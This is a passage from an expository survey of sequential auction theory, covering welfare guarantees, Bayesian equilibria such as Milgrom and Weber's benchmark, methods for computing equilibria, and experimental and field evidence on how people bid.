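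The proof asks what a bidder could gain by taking the item that the best allocation would give them. Suppose that this is item j for bidder i, that its equilibrium price is pⱼ, and that bidder i actually wins the set Aᵢ. Bidder i could follow its equilibrium strategy until j comes up, bid just above pⱼ, and then stop bidding. The rivals see nothing unusual before that bid, so bidder i wins j. In equilibrium this can't be an improvement:

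vᵢ(Aᵢ) − all of i's payments ≥ vᵢ(j) − pⱼ − i's payments before j

Bidder i's total payments are at least its payments before j, so vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(j) − pⱼ. This also holds if bidder i wins j in equilibrium. Adding up over all bidders gives

equilibrium welfare ≥ best welfare − sum of the prices

No bidder pays more in total than its items are worth to it, because it could have stayed out of the auctions. The sum of the prices is therefore at most the equilibrium welfare, and the best possible welfare is at most twice the equilibrium welfare.

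The argument holds for any Nash equilibrium, since the deviating bidder doesn't rely on how rivals would respond afterwards. If bidders randomize, bidder i doesn't know the price in advance, but a bid of twice the expected price wins at least half the time. The guarantee then falls from a half to a quarter.

Paes Leme and colleagues also show that some welfare can be lost. In their example, given here with round numbers, the seller offers A, then B, then C, and each bidder wants only one item.

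| Bidder | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The best allocation gives A to bidder 2, B to bidder 4 and C to bidder 3, for a welfare of 29. But bidder 2 does better by letting bidder 1 take A for nothing. Bidder 3 then expects to face bidder 2 in the bidding for C, so it buys B for 9, and bidder 2 gets C for nothing. Welfare is 21 and the prices add up to 9. Their sum, 30, is just above 29, as the proof requires. As bidder 1's value approaches 0 and bidder 4's approaches 10, the best welfare approaches one and a half times the equilibrium welfare.

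### Bidders who want many items

The guarantee gets weaker when the best allocation gives several items to one bidder. Paes Leme and colleagues show that if an allocation of at most one item to each bidder reaches a fraction 1/γ of the best welfare, the equilibrium reaches at least 1/(2γ) of it. This bound is still useful if many bidders have similar values. For example, suppose the items are identical, marginal values never rise, there are more bidders than items, and the bidders' values for a first item differ by at most 20%. Equilibrium welfare is then at least 40% of the best.

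No constant fraction of the best allocation's value is guaranteed in general, even if every bidder is either additive or unit-demand. Feldman and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of items or bidders, whichever is smaller. In their sale, described earlier, two additive bidders protect their later profits by letting small bidders take all the early items. The best allocation would give one of the additive bidders every early item, but that bidder would gain only one early item by departing from the equilibrium.

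If the seller offered all the items at once, an additive bidder could outbid the small bidders on every item before anyone could respond. This is why simultaneous sales, with a separate auction for each item, have constant guarantees for much wider classes of valuation. In sequential sales, Feldman and colleagues find losses of up to a factor of k when bidders want at most k items each. They also find losses that grow with the size of the sale when additive bidders have fixed budgets, even if each bidder's contribution to welfare is capped at its budget.

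The limit on welfare loss also depends on the payment rule. The proof for unit-demand bidders relies on a bidder being able to take an item by paying just above its price, which a second-price auction doesn't allow. Paes Leme and colleagues show that with second-price rounds the welfare loss can be arbitrarily large, even if every bidder is additive.

### Ruling out more equilibria

*Optimistic-Conservative Bidding in Sequential Auctions* describes every outcome that an equilibrium without random bids can produce if dominated bids are allowed. A set of winners and prices is possible if no bidder ends with a loss and none would gain from the deviation used in the proof above, which is to follow the plan up to some item, take it at its price and then stop. If anyone deviates, everyone bids on each remaining item the highest marginal value any bidder has for it, so nobody makes a further profit.

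Many strange outcomes pass this test. Suppose the seller offers ten identical items to two additive bidders, A, who values each item at 10, and B, who values each at 1. In one equilibrium, B wins the first nine items at a price of 1 each, and A wins only the last. If A wins an item earlier, B bids 10 on every later item. Welfare is 19 out of a possible 100.

To fix this, the paper limits each bid to the item's marginal value minus the profit the bidder expects from the rest of the sale. A bidder who unexpectedly wins at such a bid is no worse off than if the sale had gone as planned. If all bidders are additive, the only outcome that remains is that the bidder with the highest value for each item wins it and pays the second-highest value.

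If all bidders are unit-demand, the limit is enough only when the seller also chooses the order of sale well. The equilibrium then produces the lowest market-clearing prices. At market-clearing prices, every item sells and every bidder gets what they like best at those prices.

In the example with items A, B and C, these prices are 1 for each item, and the right order is B, C, A. Bidder 3 can buy C later for 1, so it bids only 1 for B, and bidder 4 wins B. Bidder 2 can buy A later for 1, so it bids only 1 for C, and bidder 3 wins C. Bidder 2 then buys A. Welfare is 29 instead of 21, but the seller collects 3 instead of 9, so a seller who cares about revenue may prefer the order with lower welfare. The seller also has to know the bidders' valuations to find the right order.

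Gkatzelis, McAfee and Paes Leme (2025) change the auction's rules in *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers* and prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium is then efficient. A buyer asks sellers for prices one after another. Each seller sees the earlier prices and names a final one, and the buyer chooses whom to buy from after seeing all the prices. The result holds whatever value the buyer puts on each combination of goods.

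Suppose a buyer would pay 100 cents for a fork or for a pair of chopsticks. The fork costs its seller 50 cents, and two other sellers each have one chopstick that costs them 10. If all three name prices at once, there is an equilibrium where each chopstick seller asks for 95 and the buyer pays 100 for the fork. Neither chopstick seller can profit by cutting their price alone. If the sellers name prices in turn and the fork seller goes last, the first chopstick seller asks for 40, the second for 10 and the fork seller for 50. The buyer then gets the chopsticks, assuming ties favour the chopstick sellers.

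The proof works backwards from the last offer. After any number of offers, the winners will be the set of sellers that is best for the buyer if we count those who have made offers at their prices and the others at their costs. Each seller who can be in that set asks for the highest price that keeps them in it. Before anyone has made an offer, every seller counts at cost, so the winning set is the efficient one. The same result holds for a second format, in which prices fall and a seller can freeze their own price and stay in. The buyer's total payment can still vary widely between formats that choose the same sellers.

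These results don't carry over to the ordinary sequential auction, where each item has a final winner before the next one goes on sale.

### Trends are not bids

A bidder in a sale of identical items can expect prices to stay flat or fall, but this is no reason to wait. In the earlier sale with prices of 5 and 3, the price falls to 3 only because bidder 2 buys the first item. If bidder 2 waits for the second item instead, bidder 1 wins the first and the price of the second becomes 6. Bidder 2 then earns nothing, whereas buying the first item for 5 would have earned it 1.

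The welfare guarantee is even less help to a bidder, because it covers total welfare and not any one bidder's share. In the example with items A, B and C, bidder 4 makes nothing under one selling order and 8 under the other, and the guarantee holds for both. A bidder could use the deviation in the proof as a bidding plan only if they knew the item's equilibrium price.

The greedy plan comes closest to specifying an actual bid. In the ten-item sale, if bidder 2 never bids above marginal value, bidder 1 is sure to win at least four items by bidding slightly more than zero in every round. To choose that bid, bidder 1 has to know that a seventh item is worth nothing to bidder 2.

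## Equilibrium when bidders do not know each other's values

A bidder who doesn't know exactly what a seventh item is worth to a rival may still know how likely each possible value is. Models with private values usually treat each valuation as a random draw from a distribution that everyone knows, with each bidder seeing only their own draw. A strategy is then a rule that gives a bid for every value the bidder might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each bidder's rule maximizes their expected profit at every such value, given the distribution and the rivals' rules.

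In a sequence of auctions, bidders also learn about each other's values from earlier prices. Suppose three bidders each want one item, and their values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If everyone bids a third of their value on the first item and it sells for 0.3, the winner's value must have been 0.9. Each loser now knows that the other loser's value is below 0.9.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore consists of a strategy for every bidder and a belief about the rivals' values after every history. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, set three conditions:

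1. After every history and at every value, a bidder's strategy earns the highest expected profit in the rest of the sale, given the beliefs and the rivals' strategies.
2. At the start, the beliefs match the distribution of values.
3. After each round, the bidders update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. A value becomes more likely if a bidder with that value would probably have made the bids that the round revealed.

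The first condition serves the purpose that subgame perfection serves when values are known. Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after a bid that the strategies never produce, such as a bid of 0.5 when nobody should bid more than a third, so the definition lets theorists choose the belief. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, note that theorists still disagree about the right definition when values and bids can be any number in a range.

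### Hiding a high value

Bids reveal values, so a bidder may want to bid low early to look weak. Suppose that the seller announces every bid after the first of two first-price rounds, and that higher values always bring higher bids. The two losers can then infer each other's values. A bidder with a value of 0.8 could bid zero on the first item, and both rivals would conclude that this bidder's value is zero. One rival wins the first item. The other expects no competition for the second and bids almost nothing, so the bidder with a value of 0.8 wins it by bidding slightly more.

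That earns nearly 0.8, the most anyone with this value could get. Everyone would want to do the same, so no rule under which higher values always lead to higher bids can be an equilibrium here. Bidders would have to make their bids reveal less about their values, for example by choosing some bids at random.

If the seller announces only the winning bid and each bidder wants one item, the problem disappears, because the only bidder whose value becomes public has left the sale. A bidder who wants several items stays after winning, and rivals then know how high that bidder's values are.

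### The benchmark of Milgrom and Weber

Milgrom and Weber solved the case in which the items are identical, each bidder wants only one, and the values are independent draws from the same distribution. In a 1999 foreword, they recall that they had informally expected prices to rise during such a sale. The falling prices in the RCA lease auction and reports of the same pattern at wine auctions led them to look for a proof.

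Their solution for three bidders, two items, uniform values and first-price rounds is short enough to work out here. If the first winner had value w, each of the two bidders left in the last round believes that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and w. Suppose the rival bids half their value. A bidder with value x who bids b then wins with probability 2b/w, so their expected profit is (x − b) × 2b/w. This is largest at b = x/2, whatever w is, so bidding half one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same.

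Suppose that the bidder with value x bids in the first round as if their value were a lower number z. Let β(z) be that bid, and let w be the higher of the two rivals' values.

- If w is below z, which has probability z², the bidder wins at β(z).
- If w is between z and x, the bidder loses the first item. The price reveals w, and the remaining rival will bid less than w/2, so the bidder takes the second item for w/2.
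- If w is above x, the bidder loses the first item whichever z they choose, and bids x/2 on the second.

The higher of two uniform values has density 2w, so the first two cases contribute an expected profit of

z²(x − β(z)) + ∫ 2w(x − w/2) dw, with w running from z to x

In equilibrium, a small change in z must not raise this profit. That requires z²β(z) to equal the integral of w² from 0 to z, which is z³/3, so β(z) = z/3. Each bidder bids a third of their value on the first item and half on the second.

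A bidder with the highest value, x, can wait and buy the second item for half the stronger rival's value. That rival's value averages 2x/3, so the second item would cost x/3 on average, and the bidder offers the same amount for the first.

The highest of three uniform values averages 3/4 and the second highest averages 1/2, so the expected price is 1/4 in both rounds. Once the first item has sold, the expected price of the second equals the price of the first. The actual prices can still differ. With values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the first item sells for 0.3, which is then also the expected price of the second, but the second sells for 0.2.

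If the bidders knew each other's values, both items would sell for the lowest of the three values, as in the earlier sale with values of 10, 8 and 3. The lowest of three uniform values also averages 1/4, so private information doesn't change the average price in this benchmark. The winners don't change either, because the two bidders with the highest values still get the items.

With N bidders and K items, a bidder in a first-price round bids the expected value of the K-th strongest rival, counting those who have already won, on the assumption that every rival still in the sale has a lower value than their own. In a second-price round the bid is again the expected value of the K-th strongest rival, but on the assumption that the strongest rival still in the sale has exactly the same value as the bidder. For uniform values, the bids in round t are

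bid in round t = x × (N − K)/(N − t + 1) in first-price rounds

bid in round t = x × (N − K)/(N − t) in second-price rounds

Five bidders competing for four items in first-price rounds bid a fifth of their value, then a quarter, a third and a half.

### What the formula needs

These bids don't depend on any rival's exact value, so the abrupt jumps of the complete-information equilibrium do not arise. They do depend on several other assumptions:

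- **The number of bidders.** With four bidders instead of three, the right bids for two items are x/2 and 2x/3 instead of x/3 and x/2. A bidder who overlooks one rival bids much too little.
- **The distribution.** Suppose high values are more common, so that the chance of a value below v is v² instead of v. The bids become 8x/15 and 2x/3, and the first bid rises by 60%.
- **The same distribution for everyone.** If one bidder tends to have higher values than another, each needs a separate rule, and a system of differential equations links the rules. According to Pieroth and colleagues, no general method solves such systems.
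- **Independent values.** If one bidder's high estimate makes high estimates by others more likely, as it may for a painting, the price tends to rise from round to round in Milgrom and Weber's equilibrium.
- **One item each.** Otherwise the winner stays in the sale, and both the later competition and the motive to hide a value change.
- **The same rule for everyone.** Even if all the other assumptions hold, nothing forces identical bidders to bid identically.

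### Many equilibria in the same sale

*Price expectations in IPV sequential second-price auctions* (Lebrun, 2024) shows how much the last assumption matters under second-price rules. With three bidders, two items and uniform values, everyone in the benchmark equilibrium bids half their value on the first item and their full value on the second. In a second equilibrium, bidder 1 bids nothing on the first item, whatever their value, while bidders 2 and 3 each bid v − v²/2, where v is their own value. If bidder 2 or 3 has a value of 0.6, they bid 0.42 instead of 0.30.

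Bidders 2 and 3 bid more because they now gain less on average by waiting for the second item. In the benchmark, a bidder who only just loses the first item knows that the remaining rival has a lower value. Here the remaining rival is bidder 1, who bids zero whatever their value and so may have a higher one. The two bidders with the highest values still win, and both items still sell for 1/4 on average.

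In a third kind of equilibrium, a bidder can win an item while someone with a higher value gets nothing. Bidder 1 bids more than the benchmark when their value is below some cutoff, and the others bid less. With a cutoff of 0.8, bidder 1 bids 0.275 with a value of 0.4, and a rival bids the same amount with a value of 0.64. Bidder 1 can therefore beat rivals with values of 0.6 and 0.5. The rival with 0.6 then buys the second item at 0.5, and the rival with 0.5 gets nothing. Each cutoff gives a different equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. None of them uses dominated strategies, and every bid is optimal given the bidder's beliefs.

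The average price need not stay constant in the inefficient equilibria. For uniform values, it rises from the first item to the second. Lebrun proves that whenever there are more bidders than items, an equilibrium with a falling average price exists if high values become rare quickly enough somewhere in the distribution. At that point, the density has to shrink by more than (K + 2)% when the share of bidders with higher values shrinks by 1%, where K is the number of items. For two items, the threshold is 4%.

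Budgets can create several equilibria even when all bidders follow the same rule. *Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Pitchik, 2008) studies two bidders and two different goods. Each bidder privately knows their budget and values, and the budget is large enough for either good but smaller than the two values combined. Pitchik chooses the range of budgets so that each bidder buys one good. The winner of the first good bids all their remaining money on the second, and that bid sets the price the other bidder pays. The seller therefore always collects the first winner's whole budget. For example, if the first winner had 14 and paid 8, the other bidder pays 6.

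The same sale can have one equilibrium that raises as much revenue as possible and another that allocates the goods efficiently. Revenue is highest when the richer bidder wins the first good, and the allocation is efficient when the winner is the bidder with the stronger preference for the first good over the second. Choosing the order of sale can leave only one equilibrium. For example, suppose richer bidders also value a painting more, while a lawn mower is worth the same to everybody. If the painting is sold first, the only equilibrium is efficient and raises the most revenue.

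### Why backward induction fails

When bidders know each other's values, the last round can be solved without knowing how they planned to bid earlier. With private values, last-round bids depend on bidders' beliefs about each other's values, and those beliefs depend on the rules that the bidders followed in earlier rounds. The rules in turn depend on what the bidders expect to earn in the last round.

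The benchmark avoids this circle because half one's value is the right final bid whatever the first winner's value was. Other first-round rules would bring the circle back. If everyone with a value above 0.6 bid 0.2 on the first item, bidders could infer from a price of 0.2 only that the winner's value was above 0.6. A bidder who also had a value above 0.6 but lost the tie should then bid a little less than half of it on the final item. There are also infinitely many subgames, because there are infinitely many possible prices and each leads to its own beliefs.

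Thoma and colleagues handle this circularity by including the beliefs in the state, along with the round and the past winners. How the beliefs arose then no longer matters once the state is known, so backward induction works again. To keep the number of states finite, they divide the range of values into 100 intervals and require a bidder to make the same bid throughout each one. Only finitely many prices, and so finitely many beliefs, can then occur. If a bidder makes a bid that the strategies never produce, the program picks a belief from the same finite list.

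The program starts from the last round and solves each state as a single auction. It computes each bidder's best reply to the others' current rules, moves the rules part of the way towards these replies, and repeats this 100 times. The rules may never settle, so a second program estimates an upper limit on what any bidder could gain by departing from the final rules, at any value and after any history. It relies on a proof that the total gain is at most the sum of the largest gains from changing the bid in each remaining round alone. Within an interval the gain is largest at one of the ends, so the second program tests only the ends.

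Pieroth and colleagues instead train neural networks that take a bidder's value and what the bidder has seen so far, and return a bid. The networks bid against each other in the sale thousands of times, and after each batch the training program adjusts every network towards bids that would have earned more. After 10,000 steps, a separate program searches for a better reply to the learned strategies, using a grid of 64 levels for values and bids and about two million simulated sales.

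Both teams tested their methods on the uniform benchmark, where the right answer is known:

| | Thoma and colleagues | Pieroth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders and items | 3 and 2, 4 and 3, 5 and 4 | 2 and 1, 3 and 2, 5 and 4 |
| Typical error in the bids (values run from 0 to 1) | 0.005 to 0.014 | 0.005 to 0.014 |
| Computing time | 4 to 176 processor-core hours to solve | 2 minutes (two rounds) to 5 hours (four rounds) to check |
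| What the check covers | Gains at every value, after every history | Average gain before the bidders learn their values |

The two checks differ in strength. An average can hide bad play at rare values or after unusual histories, so the learned strategies are approximate Nash equilibria but may not be perfect Bayesian equilibria. Pieroth and colleagues prove that their check works if a player's profit changes continuously with the bids, but in an auction profit jumps when a losing bid becomes a winning one. For the four-round first-price sale, the estimated gain from the best deviation was as low as −0.0016. A true best reply can't earn less than the strategy it replaces, so the search fell short of the best reply's profit by at least 0.0016.

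Both methods are mainly useful for sales whose equilibrium has no known formula. Thoma and colleagues solved a second-price sale of two items in which one bidder wants only the first, another only the second, and a third the pair. They estimated that no bidder could gain more than about 0.00015 by deviating, when the pair is worth up to 2. Pieroth and colleagues found approximate equilibria for risk-averse bidders whose values are related, and estimated that deviating would gain a bidder at most 0.002.

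They also gave each of three identical bidders a separate network in a second-price sale of two items. In the first round, two of the networks bid more than the benchmark prescribes and the third bid less, as in Lebrun's equilibrium with a waiting bidder. Each earned about 0.247, close to the benchmark's 0.25. In first-price sales, the networks returned to the symmetric rule. A learned solution is therefore one equilibrium among several, and the training procedure partly determines which one.

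### Hardness with private values

Neither method was run with more than five bidders or four items in these tests, and there are theoretical reasons to expect trouble in larger sales. Pieroth and colleagues report a result by Cai and Papadimitriou (2014) on simultaneous second-price auctions in which bidders value combinations of items. In that setting, both approximating a Bayesian equilibrium and checking a proposed one are NP-hard. These results do not apply directly to sequential sales, but they show how hard complicated valuations can make the problem even when bidders do not update their beliefs between sales.

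Equilibria can be hard to compute even when only one item is sold. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of a single first-price auction is PPAD-complete, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Their proof requires a finite list of allowed bids and lets two bidders hold different beliefs about the distribution of a third bidder's value. A one-item sale is a special case of a sequential auction, so the hardness carries over to sequential auctions with such beliefs.

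For a single item, an equilibrium can be computed efficiently under the usual assumption that all bidders' values come from the same distribution. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for this case. The algorithm guesses the profit of a bidder with the highest possible value, then works down from that value to find the values at which bidders switch from one allowed bid to the next.

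Suppose two bidders have uniform values and may bid only 0 or 0.25, with a coin toss for ties. Guess that a bidder with value 1 earns 0.5. A bid of 0.25 must then win two thirds of the time, which happens if bidders switch from 0 to 0.25 at a value of 1/3. A bidder with that value earns 1/18 from either bid, so the guess is right. If the guess were wrong, a bidder at the threshold would earn more from one bid than the other, and the better bid would show whether the guess was too high or too low. The algorithm uses this to halve the range of possible guesses each time, so each extra digit of accuracy takes little extra computation.

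The ordinary case, in which bidders have different value distributions that everyone knows, falls between these two results. The complexity of computing an equilibrium in this case is still an open question under the usual rule of breaking ties at random. In a sequence of auctions, the 2026 algorithm applies at best to the last round, and only if the remaining bidders still have the same value distribution.

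### Little reason to follow the equilibrium

If we put β(z) = z/3 into the expected profit in the benchmark, z cancels out and leaves 2x³/3. A bidder with value x therefore has the same expected profit whether they bid x/3, less, or nothing on the first item, provided they then use the first price to choose their second bid.

*Mimic Martingales in Sequential Auctions* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2023) proves that this holds for any number of identical items and any common distribution. A bidder who sits out some rounds infers the last winner's value from the price. If that value is lower than their own, they bid in the next round as that winner would have. Otherwise they return to the equilibrium rule. Their expected profit is the same as in equilibrium no matter when they start or stop sitting out, even if they decide by tossing a coin.

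They compare this to a game in which a dealer turns over a shuffled pack one card at a time and the player must bet once that the next card will be red. The share of red cards left goes up and down, but its expected change is always zero, so every plan for when to bet wins half the time. The price a waiting bidder can expect to pay also goes up and down with an expected change of zero.

Waiting costs money if the items get worse during the sale. Bidding too much also costs money, but very little. In the three-bidder benchmark, a bidder with value x who bids as if it were a higher number z reduces their expected profit by (z − x)³/3. For example, a bidder with value 0.5 who bids 0.2 instead of 0.167 on the first item reduces an expected profit of 0.208 by about 0.0003.

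A bidder who sits out the first round can reduce the seller's revenue. With values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, both items sell for 0.3 in equilibrium. If the strongest bidder sits out the first round, the bidder with 0.6 wins at 0.2. The strongest bidder then bids 0.3 and wins the second item, so the seller collects 0.5 instead of 0.6. The bidder with 0.6 gains the 0.1 that the seller loses. If one of the three always sits out the first round, the seller's average revenue falls from 0.50 to about 0.47.

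This equilibrium is a weak prediction because a bidder loses nothing by departing from it while the rivals keep to the equilibrium rule. Van Essen and Wooders conclude that bidders may find the equilibrium hard to learn, and may drift away from it even after reaching it. Once the rivals notice that someone is waiting, they may do better with other bids, and the sale can move towards a different equilibrium, such as Lebrun's.

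The seller can strengthen the incentive by keeping the winning bid secret. In first-price rounds the equilibrium bids stay the same, but a waiting bidder no longer learns how high the first winner's value was. In the three-bidder sale, a bidder with a value of 1 who skips the first item can then earn at most 0.59 on average, compared with 0.67 for following the equilibrium.

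## How people bid in sequential auctions

Real bidders may not follow the equilibrium, since some departures from it don't reduce their profit. Experimenters can test this in the laboratory by assigning each subject a value, paying out profits in cash, and comparing every bid with the equilibrium bid. In several experiments, subjects bid sensibly on the last item, when they had no later items to consider, and less well on earlier ones.

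### Full value or zero

Wang (2006), in *The eBay Market as Sequential Second Price Auctions*, sold three identical items to groups of five bidders who each wanted one. The 75 subjects were Caltech students, and their values were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Some groups made sealed second-price bids. The others had 60 seconds per item to enter and raise a maximum bid, as on eBay, and the winner paid the second-highest maximum. In both formats, Milgrom and Weber's second-price formula gives the equilibrium bids. With these bids, each item sells for 33.3 on average.

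| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium bid, as a share of value | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Fitted bid, sealed format | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Fitted bid, eBay format | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Average price, sealed format | 39.0 | 36.6 | 33.0 |
| Average price, eBay format | 36.5 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The fitted bids were close to equilibrium, but many individual bids were not. Wang matched each bid to the nearest of several bidding rules. Of about 400 sealed bids on the first item, 181 were closest to the bidder's full value, 56 to zero and 163 to the equilibrium bid. In the eBay format the three groups were about equal, although some bidders may have bid nothing because the price had already passed their limit.

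A mixture of full-value bids and zeros can average out to about half, which is why the fitted bids look right. The effect is easier to see in prices, because the second-highest bid sets them. Subjects who bid their full value pushed up the early prices, and the winners then left the sale. Practice didn't remove the effect from the sealed format, where the first item still sold for 39.8 on average in the last five of 15 rounds. Even so, more than 90% of the bidders with the three highest values won an item in both formats.

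### Ignoring the value of waiting

When a bidder can win only one item, winning it means giving up the chance to win a later one. Otamendi, Brocas and Carrillo (2018), in *Sequential Auctions with Capacity Constraints*, tested whether people allow for this. Their 80 subjects, recruited at a university in Madrid, bid in groups of four for three goods, and each could win only one. They learned their value for a good only when it came up for sale. Values were equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 90.

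Two bidders are left for the last good. In equilibrium its winner makes 20 on average, so reaching that round is worth 10 on average. In second-price rounds, subjects should therefore bid 10 less than their value on the second good and, by the same reasoning, 15 less on the first. The table shows winners' average profits across all values and the bids of someone with a value of 60, calculated from the lines that Otamendi and colleagues fitted to the data.

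| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price bid, equilibrium | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Second-price bid, fitted | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| First-price bid, equilibrium | 37.5 | 40 | 45 |
| First-price bid, fitted | 54 | 57 | 57 |
| Winner's profit, equilibrium, either format | 27 | 25 | 20 |
| Winner's profit, second-price rounds | 10.7 | 10.3 | 23.8 |
| Winner's profit, first-price rounds | −0.9 | −3.7 | 1.8 |

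Subjects bid almost the same on every good, as if each were the only one for sale. Nearly a fifth of first-price bids were above the bidder's value, so winning with one guaranteed a loss. The experimenters didn't make subjects pay back losses, which may have encouraged a few of these bids.

People make the opposite mistake when winning the first good makes the second more valuable. They should then bid extra for the first good, but Otamendi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leufkens, Peeters and Vorsatz in which subjects did not add enough. In both cases people bid too close to what the current item is worth by itself.

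Otamendi and colleagues suggest that the group of bidders also changes during a sale, because the people who overbid most win early and leave. They compared subjects who usually won one of the first two goods under both price rules with subjects who usually won late or not at all. In first-price rounds, the early winners bid 30 above equilibrium on average and the others 14. Some difference is inevitable, since high bidders win early. But the early winners also overbid more on the third good when they reached it, by 24 compared with 11, which chance wouldn't explain.

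### Letting a rival spend its budget

When budgets are limited, the strongest bidder may do best to lose the first item on purpose. *Auction design and order of sale with budget-constrained bidders* (Bergmann and Konovalov, 2023) reports that Pitchik and Schotter tested the sale of two goods to bidders with limited budgets in 1988. When two bidders had equal budgets, selling the more expensive good first brought the seller more money.

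Bergmann and Konovalov ran a larger test of Benoît and Krishna's theory with 176 subjects at Ohio State University. Two people and a computer bid for two items, each worth the same to all bidders. Everyone knew the items' values and each bidder's budget. The computer always bid its whole budget of 20. Each subject took part in 18 sales, covering six combinations of values and budgets.

In one combination, item A is worth 60, item B is worth 30, and the two bidders have budgets of 70 and 40. Suppose the price rises until only one bidder is left.

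- If A comes first, bidder 1 buys it for 40 and has 30 left. Bidder 2 then has to pay 30 for B, so the seller collects 70.
- If B comes first, bidder 1 should let bidder 2 buy it for about 20. Bidder 2 then has only 20 left, and bidder 1 gets A for about 20. The seller collects about 40, and bidder 1 makes 40 instead of 20.

Across all the sales, the seller earned 15% more when the expensive item came first. The strongest bidder won the first item in 83.5% of the sales that started with the expensive item, but in only 41% of those that started with the cheap one. So subjects looked ahead, though not reliably. Of the 78 subjects who should have let the cheap item go at some point, 77 did so at least once, but they did so in only 59.5% of the auctions where they should have.

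Others gave up the cheap item too soon. When it came first, the strongest bidder stopped below 20 in about a third of cases, which could leave bidder 2 with more money to bid on the expensive one. Some may have hoped that bidder 2 would bid less in the second auction in return, but nothing obliged bidder 2 to do so. In the rising-price format, subjects learned to lose the cheap item more often, but they also dropped out too early more often. In the first-price format, where they could not watch their rivals drop out, they showed no clear learning. Only 27% of all auctions fitted the theory closely.

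### What bidders infer from early bids

Hiding a high value early in the sale makes sense only if rivals draw conclusions from early bids. In *An Experimental Study on Sequential Auctions with Privately Known Capacities*, Corazzini, Galavotti and Valbonesi (2019) had subjects bid for contracts in two first-price auctions and asked for their beliefs after the first. Each bidder knew only its own capacity for taking on work.

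Bidders with limited capacity bid more cautiously on the first contract, as they should, and bids on the second contract were broadly rational. But subjects' stated beliefs did not match how their rivals had bid. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that subjects understood that winning early uses up capacity but did not see that early bids carry information. If bidders commonly miss this, a bidder gains little by hiding a high value.

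### Wine, basketball players and used cars

Evidence from real sales is harder to interpret because researchers can't see the bidders' values. The best-known finding, from Ashenfelter in 1989, is that identical lots of wine tend to sell for less later in the sale. Economists call this the afternoon effect or the declining price anomaly. Van den Berg and colleagues found the same pattern in Dutch rose auctions.

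Falling prices conflict with Milgrom and Weber's benchmark for independent values, but bidders are not necessarily making mistakes, since prices also fall in some of the equilibria described earlier. The first lot is also worth more than the later ones when its winner may buy the others at the same price.

Boudreau and Shunda (2016), in *Sequential auctions with budget constraints*, studied fantasy basketball drafts, in which participants with equal budgets fill imaginary teams by bidding for players auctioned one at a time. On average, bids followed the published recommended prices. But according to Bergmann and Konovalov's summary of this work, individuals often bid too much early on, then too little, then too much again at the end.

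*Explaining Early Bidding in Informationally-Restricted, Ascending-Bid Auctions* (Cho, Paarsch and Rust, 2024) studies 11,259 online auctions in which a Korean rental-car company sold its old cars from 2003 to 2007. The bidders were professionals, mostly used-car dealers. Each auction lasted two minutes. Bidders could raise their bids at any time, but saw only whether their own bid was currently the highest. The highest bidder paid their own bid.

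Cho and colleagues show that there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which everyone waits until the last instant and bids as in a sealed first-price auction. The dealers did not generally bid this way. In more than half of the auctions, the winner had raised their bid in many small steps, and in fewer than 5% the winner made a single bid in the last two seconds. One dealer bid $14,690 after 1.3 seconds for a car on which nobody else bid more than $7,210.

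Cho and colleagues' findings are limited evidence about sequential auctions, because the early bidding took place within the sale of one car and they did not study how buying one car affects bids on the next. They also rule out equilibria with early bidding only in an example with two bidders and two periods, and leave open whether such equilibria exist in more complex cases. Their evidence is therefore strong against the equilibrium in which everyone waits, but weaker against perfect Bayesian equilibrium in general.

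### Limited reasoning, inattention and risk aversion

Wang explains the experimental bids with a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 bidder bids their full value on every item. A level-1 bidder expects everyone else to do that, so they skip the first two items and bid their value on the third, after the strongest rivals have left. A level-2 bidder expects three level-0 rivals and one level-1 rival, so they skip the first item and bid less than their value on the second. Some bidders instead play the equilibrium.

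With two level-0 bidders and one of each other type, simulated prices in the sealed format were 40.6, 34.6 and 34.5, reasonably close to the actual 39.0, 36.6 and 33.0. In the eBay format, the model predicted a price of 32.8 for the second item, but it sold for 37.7.

The model also fits the individual bids far better than a straight line does, but this is weak evidence because Wang assigned each bid to its nearest type after seeing it. On the first item the types bid zero, half their value or all of it, so any bid between zero and the full value is within a quarter of the value of some type's bid. The clusters of bids at zero and at full value are better evidence for the model.

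People do not ignore the future completely, though. Bergmann and Konovalov calculated that if every bidder considered only the current item, the order of sale would not affect revenue in four of their six combinations, but in the experiment it did. A mixture of this short-sighted prediction and the equilibrium prediction best explained actual revenue.

Cho and colleagues explain bidding in the car auctions by inattention. In their model, a dealer may be distracted in any given second, and placing a bid takes effort. A dealer who knows this bids earlier and higher than one who can watch every moment. The researchers estimated each dealer's value for the car, effort of bidding and chance of distraction separately for every auction, using 533 sales of one Hyundai model. The model accounts for early bidding and for the final bids, but it predicts much lower first bids than the dealers made, a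 serious failure given its roughly 16,000 adjustable parameters. Cho and colleagues suspect some irrationality, but say risk aversion could also play a part.

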